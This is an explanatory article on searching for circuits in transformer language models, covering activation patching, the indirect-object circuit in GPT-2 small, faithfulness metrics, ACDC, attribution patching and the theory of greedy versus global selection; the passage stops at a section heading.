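# Greedy, beam and global search for circuits in neural networks

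## What a circuit is and why finding one is a search problem

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that accounts for one of the network's behaviours. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies how each component of a trained network helps turn its input into its output. Finding a circuit means choosing which components to keep from the hundreds or thousands that a language model may have. Most of them seem to contribute little to any one narrow task.

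Most methods test the components separately and keep those whose removal does the most damage. This takes little compute, but in principle it can miss the set that matters. Suppose two components do the same job and either one is enough. Removing either alone changes nothing, so a method that tests each alone discards both and loses the behaviour. How often trained networks contain such arrangements, and whether a wider search is worth the extra compute, are empirical questions that need some definitions first.

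### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block transforms the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this field usually study, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one number per vocabulary token. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

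Because components only add to the stream, the input of any component is the sum of the token embeddings and the outputs of everything before it. We can therefore draw the model as a directed graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the final output. An edge runs from each node to every later one, even across many layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is that high because each head has three separate inputs: the query and the key, which together determine which positions the head reads from, and the value, which determines what it copies. The heads receive 31,320 of these edges, the MLP blocks 1,014 and the output 157.

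A path is a chain of edges from input to output, and paths vastly outnumber edges. Even without the three-way split, a path can pass through one of a layer's 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP block or around it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26^12, roughly 10^17, paths across 12 layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) leaves out path-level experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

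A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, which researchers can specify as a set of nodes or a set of edges. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, though some work uses single neurons or whole layers.

### Patching

To test whether a component matters, researchers overwrite its activation (the vector it outputs) and check how the model's answer changes. The simplest option is to overwrite it with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received in training, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Patching instead uses the component's activation from another input.

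The experimenter picks a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a similar corrupted prompt that has a different correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so patching between them reveals the components that handle the landmark's identity. It does not reveal components that respond identically to both prompts, even if the behaviour depends on them. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore helps define the task.

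Patching can put corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) to show which components the behaviour needs, or clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) to show which components are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to stress that the two are not symmetric. If a component C needs both A and B, as in an AND gate, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If C needs just one of them, as in an OR gate, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other is still clean. Two components that do the same job form an OR gate. In a network that contains both kinds of gate, patching one component at a time will miss some components in either direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise gives redundant circuits as a reason to supplement patching with other interventions,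 including control patches on unrelated states.

Patching a node changes what every later component receives, while patching an edge changes the input to only one component. Edge patching is therefore more precise, but it requires many more tests.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

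A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, out of the model's 144, that carry out something close to this procedure. They write head 6 of layer 9 as 9.6, numbering both heads and layers from zero.

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before and where |
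| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name (S for subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
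| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Push against the name they read, lowering the right answer's logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little until the name movers are gone, then supply much of the answer |

The team worked backward from the output with a technique they named path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, held the other heads fixed so that the change could reach only a chosen receiver, and measured the effect on the logit difference. When the receiver was the final logits, patching three heads (the name movers) cut the difference sharply, and patching two others (the negative name movers) raised it. The team then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads, and further steps back led them to the early heads. They found the backup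 name movers only when they removed all three name movers and ran the first test again.

The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in place, and the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first are removed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A proposed circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before when everything outside the circuit has been patched. Most recent work puts this on a common scale. Let *m* be the measure of behaviour, usually the logit difference, *N* the full network, *C* the circuit, and ∅ the network with every component patched. Then

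$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 3.5, the fully patched model −0.5 and the circuit 2.5, faithfulness is 3.0/4.0, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's score. Values can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer.

Wang and colleagues used the plain gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This figure depends heavily on how one removes the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages at selected token positions. When Miller and colleagues kept the averages and positions but ablated edges instead of heads, the median for the same circuit rose well above 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. They conclude that a set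 of prompts defines a best circuit only once the ablation method and metric are also fixed. The same problem affects circuit searches, because a search can only optimise the measure it is given.

Faithfulness also doesn't test whether a circuit includes redundant parts of the mechanism. If two parallel sub-circuits can each do the task, either one alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for completeness, which means that removing any subset *K* of the circuit should hurt the circuit and the full model about equally. If *F* is the average logit difference, the incompleteness score |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*N* \ *K*)| should stay small for every *K*. When *C* is one of the two parallel sub-circuits and *K* is all of *C*, the score is large because the circuit is empty but the model can still do the task with the other sub-circuit.

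They tried this on a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full 26-head circuit, but knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed those tests but failed a harder one, in which the team added heads to *K* one at a time to make the score as large as possible. The score reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so verifying completeness is also a search problem.

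Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. For every component *v* in the circuit, there should be a set *K* of other circuit components such that removing *v* after removing *K* has a large effect, measured by |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)|. The S-inhibition head 8.10 shows why the definition needs *K*. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference is 1.01, and removing 8.10 as well lowers it to 0.24. Some of the 26 heads barely meet the criterion, with effects of around 1% of the model's logit difference.

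### Scoring a method across circuit sizes

A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so a single faithfulness figure means little without a size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, ask each method for circuits of many sizes and summarise the resulting curve. With *C*ₖ for the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges,

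$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines to form a curve. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under this curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. If a circuit is made of nodes, every edge that leaves those nodes counts toward its size.

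Two invented methods, measured at five sizes, show how the numbers can disagree:

| | *k* = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.39 |

Between *k* = 0.1 and 0.2, method A averages 0.7 over a width of 0.1, which adds 0.07 to its CPR; the other intervals work the same way. Method B scores better on CPR because it finds the helpful components first and leaves the harmful ones for last. Method A scores better on CMD because its circuits behave more like the model. Mueller and colleagues defined both metrics because researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two aims, finding what helps performance and finding whatever affects it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can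 penalise a method for correctly finding components with negative effects. The metric is still in use; *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, reports CMD scores for Llama 3.1.

### How many circuits there are

Each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is either in a circuit or out of it, which gives 2^144 possible circuits, about 2 × 10^43. Fixing the size at 26 heads still leaves about 3 × 10^28. Choosing edges instead of heads gives far more possibilities. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the search algorithm ACDC, counts about 32,000 edges in the model, so the number of edge subsets has more than 9,000 digits. The paper's edge-by-edge version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, roughly 3% of the total.

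Searching for a circuit is hard because components interact, meaning that their joint effect is not just the sum of their separate effects. If every head contributed a fixed amount whatever else was present, 144 tests and a sort would find the highest-scoring set of any size, despite the huge number of candidates. Edges depend on one another even in the simplest case, because an edge carries clean information only if other kept edges link its source back to the input. Hanna and colleagues therefore prune any node that their selection leaves without incoming or outgoing edges.

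### Scoring and selection

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical method as scoring every component or edge and then selecting a subset. Papers often introduce both stages together as one new method, which makes it hard to tell which stage brought an improvement.

An attribution score estimates how much one component or edge matters. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, and a refinement called EAP-IG averages gradients over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. A selection step then uses the scores to choose the circuit. The simplest rule keeps the *n* edges with the largest absolute scores, while a greedy search adds edges step by step. Ranking by signed score would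 give a circuit that performs better but would discard parts like the negative name movers. Some algorithms, including ACDC, combine scoring and selection by testing each edge against the current circuit.

Scoring edges and selecting them can fail independently. Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search produced more faithful circuits than taking the top *n* edges, so selection matters even when the scores are fixed. Better scores also don't guarantee a better circuit. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, exact edge patching did very well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02. On the same task in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for a version of EAP-IG and 0.72 for random scores. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that each score measures the effect of removing one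 edge from an otherwise intact model, whereas a small circuit removes nearly all of them at once. More examples would not remove this limit, but gradient methods also score edges one at a time, so it cannot be the whole reason exact patching did worse.

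## How greedy methods choose components and edges

A greedy search makes the best-looking choice at each step and never reconsiders it. Three greedy procedures recur in work on circuits. ACDC starts with the whole network and deletes edges. One-shot ranking scores every edge once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Backward selection starts with only the logits and adds edges.

### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues built ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) to automate the backward patching that Wang and colleagues had done by hand on IOI. The user supplies clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. The algorithm then runs as follows:

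1. Set the current subgraph *H* to the whole network *G*, and list the nodes from output to input.
2. At the first node, take one incoming edge and patch it with its corrupted activation. All earlier deletions stay in place.
3. If the output moves away from the full model's output by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then go on to the next node.

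The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. ACDC deletes an edge when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau,$$

where *H*_new is the current subgraph without that edge. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. Thousands of deletions that each cost slightly less than τ could add up to a large loss, so the finished circuit still needs a faithfulness test.

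ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in a circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. This is good evidence that ACDC avoids irrelevant edges, but weaker evidence that it finds all the relevant ones, because the circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version.

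The user chooses the order in which ACDC tests edges. By default, it starts with later layers and, within a layer, with higher-numbered heads. Conmy and colleagues got better results on a task about continuing repeated text, in a two-layer model, by going through the heads in increasing order instead.

The choice of metric can make the order matter more. In an early version that maximised the logit difference on IOI, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, while the full model's was about 3.55. A rule that rewards closeness to the full model would judge the same edge differently above and below that value, so whether the edge was kept would depend on the subgraph's logit difference when the edge was tested. KL divergence avoids this problem because it cannot fall below its target of zero, and Conmy and colleagues recommend it as the least flawed metric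 they tried.

### One-shot ranking and attribution patching

ACDC's tests have to run in sequence, since each depends on the deletions before it. One-shot ranking instead scores every edge on the intact model and keeps the top *n*. Researchers can compute the scores exactly by patching, but most now estimate them with gradients.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) treats the loss as a straight line near the clean prompt. For an edge from node *u* to node *v*, let *z*ᵤ be the output of *u* on the clean prompt *s* and *z*ᵤ′ its output on the corrupted prompt. Let *L* be a loss, usually the task metric multiplied by −1. Then

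$$\mathrm{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s),$$

where ∇ᵥ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*. The first factor is the change that patching would make to that input, and the second is the loss's sensitivity to such a change. If the output of *u* were a single number that fell from 2 to 0.5, and the gradient were −0.4, the score would be (−1.5)(−0.4) = 0.6. Patching the edge should then lower the task metric by about 0.6.

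Once the two forward passes have given all the outputs and the backward pass all the gradients, each edge costs only a dot product.

EAP's estimates can be poor. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared them with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation and found that the estimated and exact effects were only weakly related (R² = 0.27). EAP also overestimated some of the largest effects. Yet on two of three tasks, it was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

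Overlap with a hand-found circuit is a weak standard for judging a circuit. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0.

EAP also fails when the gradient is zero at the clean prompt even though patching would change the output. KL divergence always causes this. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so every gradient vanishes there. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over *m* inputs on the line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If *e* and *e*′ are the clean and corrupted token embeddings,

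$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right).$$

With *m* = 1, this is plain EAP. Hanna and colleagues use *m* = 5, and every value they tested above 2 gave similar results.

EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six tasks, even though EAP-IG's individual estimates were not consistently more accurate. EAP's ranking of the full list of edges was closer to the ranking from exact patching. But EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most when a circuit keeps only 1 or 2% of all edges. The exact path between the prompts seems to matter little, since a simpler score that averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts did worse than EAP-IG on only one task, subject–verb agreement.

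### Backward selection from the logits

The top *n* edges need not form a connected circuit. Consider a network with four edges:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input → X | 0.9 |
| Y → logits | 0.5 |
| Input → Y | 0.4 |
| X → logits | 0.1 |

If the circuit is limited to two edges, one-shot ranking selects input → X and Y → logits. X then has no path to the output and Y receives nothing from the clean input, so pruning the dead ends leaves an empty circuit.

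Hanna and colleagues avoid half of this problem by growing the circuit backward from the logits node. At each of *n* steps, the algorithm considers the unused edges whose receiving node is already in the circuit. It adds the edge with the largest absolute score, along with its sending node if that is new. In the example, it first chooses Y → logits (0.5) over X → logits (0.1), and then input → Y (0.4) over X → logits. These two edges form a working path with a total score of 0.9.

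Hanna and colleagues liken this to a maximising version of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths. Dijkstra's algorithm also grows a set of finished nodes outward from a starting point and repeatedly takes the best option on its frontier. But backward selection lacks the guarantee that Dijkstra's algorithm has. Dijkstra's algorithm compares the total lengths of routes, so it never has to revisit a finished node as long as no edge has a negative length. Backward selection compares single edges, so it can miss a strong early edge if the later edge on its path is weak. In the example, the path through X has a total score of 1.0, but backward selection never considers its 0.9 edge because it doesn't select the 0.1 edge that follows. An integer program can compare complete edge sets and would choose the path through X.

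The search works backward from the logits and adds a node only as the sender of an edge to a node already in the circuit, so every added node has a path to the logits. Nothing ensures a connection to the input, however, so a final step prunes nodes that have no incoming edges. On subject–verb agreement, this step removed EAP's entire circuit at 100 and 200 edges. At 1,000 edges, only 807 remained, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. EAP had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, although the task requires it. Searching forward from the input would instead leave some nodes with no path to the logits.

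Studies disagree on how much this construction helps. Like Hanna and colleagues, Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that a greedy builder that keeps the circuit connected improved on plain ranking in versions of GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues use the top *n* by default and needed greedy construction for only one of their scoring methods, information flow routes. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports similar performance for one-shot selection and a Dijkstra-like construction on three GPT-2 small tasks, and adopts one-shot selection because it is faster. The benefit probably depends on the scores, because plain ranking and greedy construction will choose nearly the same circuit if the highest-scoring edges already form complete paths.

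### Two redundant components

Suppose components A and B do the same job. Patching either one alone leaves the task metric at 1, and patching both drops it to 0. ACDC and one-shot ranking treat the pair differently:

| Method | First test | Second test | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot ranking | Patch A: metric stays at 1, so A scores 0 | Restore A and patch B: metric stays at 1, so B scores 0 | Neither |
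| ACDC, A first | Patch A: metric stays at 1, so delete A | Patch B with A gone: metric falls to 0, so keep B | B |
| ACDC, B first | Patch B: metric stays at 1, so delete B | Patch A with B gone: metric falls to 0, so keep A | A |

One-shot ranking puts A and B at the bottom with the irrelevant components, so the circuit fails. Backward selection fails in the same way if it uses the same scores. ACDC's circuit works because ACDC runs the second test with the first deletion in place. But the circuit is incomplete, and whether it contains A or B depends only on the order in which ACDC visits them.

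Conmy and colleagues built such a case in a one-layer transformer. Two attention heads, with outputs *x* and *y*, feed an MLP block that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1. ACDC kept one of the two heads, while the head importance score for pruning, an older gradient ranking, kept neither.

EAP-IG can avoid this problem. At the clean input both heads output 1, where the function is flat, so EAP gives each a score of 0. Suppose that both heads output 0 at the corrupted input and that their outputs rise at the same steady rate along the line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. With five steps the outputs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient of the metric is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so each head scores 0.4 and a ranking could keep both. The averaging helps because it includes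 inputs on which both heads are partly corrupted. It would help less if the corrupted prompt changed only one of them. The next two sections cover how often real networks contain this kind of redundancy and which other interactions mislead a greedy search.

### Where each method is local

Each procedure leaves something out of view when it makes a choice:

| Method | Where it measures an edge's effect | Which edges compete | What it never reconsiders |
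|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | In the current subgraph, after earlier deletions | None; it tests one edge at a time against a fixed threshold | Every decision to delete or keep |
| One-shot ranking | In the intact model | All of them | The scores, computed once |
| Backward selection | In the intact model | Only those leading into the circuit so far | Every addition |

One-shot ranking chooses from all the edges at once, but it doesn't measure how an edge's effect changes once others are gone. ACDC improves on this by testing each edge after earlier deletions, but it tests only one edge at a time. It cannot replace two edges with a third that would have the same effect as both, or go back and remove an edge that later deletions have made useless. Conmy and colleagues remove the most obvious leftovers from their IOI circuit, which are edges that no longer lie on a path from the input.

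Backward selection combines the narrow test with a restricted choice. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) give its reliance on local decisions as the reason to try integer programming instead. Even a perfect selection step would still be affected by errors in the scores, including the zeros for A and B.

### Signed scores, magnitudes and negative heads

When the loss is minus the task metric, a positive EAP score means patching the edge should hurt performance, so the edge helps. A negative score means patching the edge should improve performance, so the edge hurts. If three edges score 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 and the circuit has room for two, ranking by signed score keeps the edges with 0.5 and 0.3, while ranking by magnitude keeps those with 0.5 and −0.4.

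Hanna and colleagues rank by score magnitude to keep components like the negative name movers, which are part of how GPT-2 small computes its answer. The MIB benchmark uses signed scores for CPR and magnitudes for CMD.

Ranking edges by magnitude can also produce small circuits that do worse than the fully corrupted model. In Elimadi's version of GPT-2 small with ordinary further training, IOI circuits chosen this way had a faithfulness of −0.97 with one edge and −1.08 with 32. Faithfulness turned positive at 128 edges and reached 0.87 at 1,000. According to Elimadi, this is probably because the top-ranked edges include some with negative effects, and their helpful counterparts are added only later. On Greater-Than, faithfulness never fell below zero.

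Nikankin and colleagues tried a compromise that fills a set share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and chooses the rest by magnitude. On validation data, it nearly halved the CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, from 0.041 to 0.022. However, it improved results on only three of six model-task pairs, and the best share varied between pairs.

The signs are not always reliable. When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on ten resampled datasets, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores for IOI in GPT-2 small changed sign at least once. Such an edge can move from one end of a signed ranking to the other, though its magnitude may be too small for either rule to select it.

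ACDC has no separate ranking rule, so whether it keeps negative heads depends on its metric. If the metric is the logit difference, deleting a harmful edge improves the metric, so ACDC always removes it. Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which this version recovered the negative name movers. KL divergence also rises when the circuit becomes more confident than the model, so with this metric ACDC can in principle keep those heads, but doing so took a very low threshold. At τ = 0.0575 ACDC found nine heads, all from the known IOI circuit and none negative. At τ = 0.00398 it kept 443 edges, which included both negative heads but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

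### Greedy searches in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these methods, including on much larger models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the general practice as taking the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%. They apply EAP-IG to GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and compare circuits made of the top 5% of edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from EAP-IG. It sums the absolute scores of all edges between the same two components and selects those edges as a group, which keeps a head's query, key and value connections together.

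Rai and colleagues also found a weakness in averaging scores across prompts before ranking them. When they mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about which object is in which box, EAP-IG returned a single circuit for both tasks. In Llama, this circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task, while the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box task. Ranking by average score had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, and this could not be seen from the combined circuit's faithfulness scores.

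Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to give a chosen digit of a number written in another base. They then searched step by step, working backward from the output positions and blocking attention from one token position to another in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on. They kept a route if the first drop in accuracy was more than 2 percentage points, and included deeper layers while each one added more than a fifth of that drop. The search ended after two failures in a row. They also searched from the source position of every route they kept.

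The resulting circuits used about 20% of the candidate connections and averaged 93.4% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the full models. Of the 18 routes that appeared in any of three separately trained models, 17 appeared in all three, so the circuit is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The search could still have missed routes, because it blocked each one in an otherwise intact model and would not detect two that can replace each other. Darade and Thorat describe their circuit as sufficient, but not as minimal or unique.

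*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) worked in the opposite direction, ranking attention heads by their separate effects and adding those that improved the circuit's accuracy. For simple singular subjects, a circuit of 12 heads chose the right verb form 65% of the time, close to the full model's 70%. For plural subjects, a circuit of 23 heads reached 53%, barely better than guessing between the two forms, while the full model reached 88%. Africa suggests that the greedy search may be a cause, because it doesn't examine all the interactions between subsets of heads. If two heads help only when both are present, adding either one first doesn't improve accuracy, so the search leaves both out. The missing information could also be in the MLP blocks, which the search did not cover, and Africa's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

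## When interactions between components defeat local choice

Sometimes two heads help only when both are present, which may have weakened Africa's plural circuit. Choosing heads in such cases is an instance of an older problem in combinatorial optimisation, which is how to choose a limited number of items when the value of each depends on the others. Researchers in that field have worked out when a greedy search does well and how badly it can do otherwise.

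### Circuit quality as a function of a set

Let *F*(*S*) be the value of a circuit *S*, given by the numerator of its faithfulness score, *m*(*S*) − *m*(∅). The empty circuit then has a value of 0. Adding a component *v* to *S* brings a marginal gain of

$$F(v \mid S) = F(S \cup \{v\}) - F(S).$$

Three classes of function differ in how this gain changes as *S* grows:

| Class | Gain from *v* as *S* grows | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
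|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Stays the same | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Submodular | Shrinks or stays the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Supermodular | Grows or stays the same | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A function *F* is submodular if *F*(*v* | *S*) ≥ *F*(*v* | *T*) whenever *T* contains *S* and *v* lies outside *T*. This property is also called diminishing returns. Supermodularity reverses the inequality, so the parts are worth more together. *Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) gives the example of summarising a document, where one sentence may make sense only next to another. Many functions are neither submodular nor supermodular, because some gains shrink while others grow.

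A search that removes components uses the damage *D*(*X*) = *F*(*V*) − *F*(*V* \ *X*) from removing *X* from the whole network *V*. If *F* is supermodular then *D* is submodular, and vice versa. For the pair in the last row of the table, adding either component alone gains nothing, but removing either one alone does the full damage of 1, and removing the second does no more. The redundant pair in the row above behaves the opposite way. How easy a pair is to find therefore depends on whether the search adds or removes components.

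### What greedy search guarantees

Suppose a greedy search starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the component with the largest marginal gain, remeasuring all the gains after each addition, until it has *K* components. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that this search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of *F* if *F* is monotone (adding a component never lowers it) and submodular, and the size limit is the only constraint.

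The proof uses the gap between the current value and the best value. At any step, adding all *K* members of the best set would close this gap. With diminishing returns, the members' separate gains add up to at least the gap, so at least one member would close 1/*K* of it or more. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After *K* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*K*)^*K* of the best value, which is always below 1/e. With a budget of two, this limit is a quarter, so greedy search reaches at least 75% of the best value.

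The argument depends on measuring again at every step, which one-shot ranking doesn't do. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) compares greedy search with one-shot ranking for choosing *k* variables in a linear regression, where the value of a set is the share of variance it explains (R²). Its guarantee for one-shot ranking includes dividing by a number that is 1 when the variables are uncorrelated and approaches *k* as they become copies of each other. One-shot ranking can fill all *k* places with copies of one variable, whereas greedy search avoids this by measuring again after choosing the first copy, when a second adds nothing to R².

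Das and Kempe also weakened the requirement of submodularity. Their submodularity ratio compares the separate gains of several items with their joint gain:

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S} \frac{\sum_{x \in S} F(x \mid L)}{F(L \cup S) - F(L)},$$

where *L* ranges over sets of items already chosen and *S* over sets of up to *k* others. A ratio of 0.5 means that some group is worth twice what its members seem to be worth separately. Das and Kempe proved that greedy search on R² reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, and Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, extended this to every monotone set function. At γ = 1 the guarantee is the familiar 63%. It falls to 39% at γ = 0.5, to about 10% at γ = 0.1, and to nothing at γ = 0.

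Bian and colleagues tightened the bound with a second number, the curvature α, which measures how far gains can shrink as the set grows. The guarantee becomes (1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ)), and for each combination of α and positive γ they constructed a function on which greedy search does no better than this. They also showed that on a monotone submodular function, a greedy set of 2*K* items gets at least 86% of the value of the best set of *K*.

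These are worst cases, and greedy search often does much better. Das and Kempe found that it performed very well on real data with strongly correlated variables, and that the submodularity ratio predicted its performance better than older measures of correlation. When Bian and colleagues tested greedy search on experimental design, it matched a semidefinite programming method that optimises all the choices together, and it usually ran about a hundred times faster.

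### Four components and a budget of two

In a small example with a ratio of zero, the circuit has room for two components. Components C and D are worth 1 each, while A and B are worth 0 alone and 5 together. Every other pair is worth the sum of its components' individual values.

| Pair | Value |
|---|---|
| A and B | 5 |
| C and D | 2 |
| A or B with C or D | 1 |

Alone, A, B, C and D gain 0, 0, 1 and 1, so greedy search first takes C or D. If it takes C, adding D gains 1 and adding A or B still gains 0, so it takes D and finishes with 2. The best pair, A and B, scores 5. Because their separate gains add up to 0 but their joint gain is 5, γ = 0 and the guarantee is trivial. Allowing a third component doesn't help, because greedy search adds A or B to C and D and stays at 2, while the best three components score 6. Beam search finds A and B only if its beam is wide enough to keep at least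 one of them after the first step.

A cleverer selection rule can't avoid this problem in general. Bai and Bilmes show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value for every monotone set function. A and B score the same as irrelevant components when tested alone, so a search has to try combinations. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs, but a search for five heads that work only together would face about 481 million possible groups.

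Deleting components instead of adding them solves this example. The full set has a value of 7. Removing either A or B lowers the value by 5, while removing either C or D lowers it by 1, so both a noising-based ranking and greedy deletion would keep A and B. Since ACDC and most attribution scores work by noising, pairs like A and B are not their main weakness.

Greedy deletion fails in other cases. Suppose a component E is worth 4 alone, A and B are again worth 5 together and nothing alone, and E adds nothing once both are present. Starting from all three, removing E leaves the value unchanged, while removing A or B lowers it by 1. Greedy deletion removes the component whose loss lowers the value least, so it removes E first. If the circuit may contain only one component, the search must then remove A or B, which leaves a value of 0. The best single component is E, which greedy addition would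 pick first.

### Why circuits need not meet the conditions

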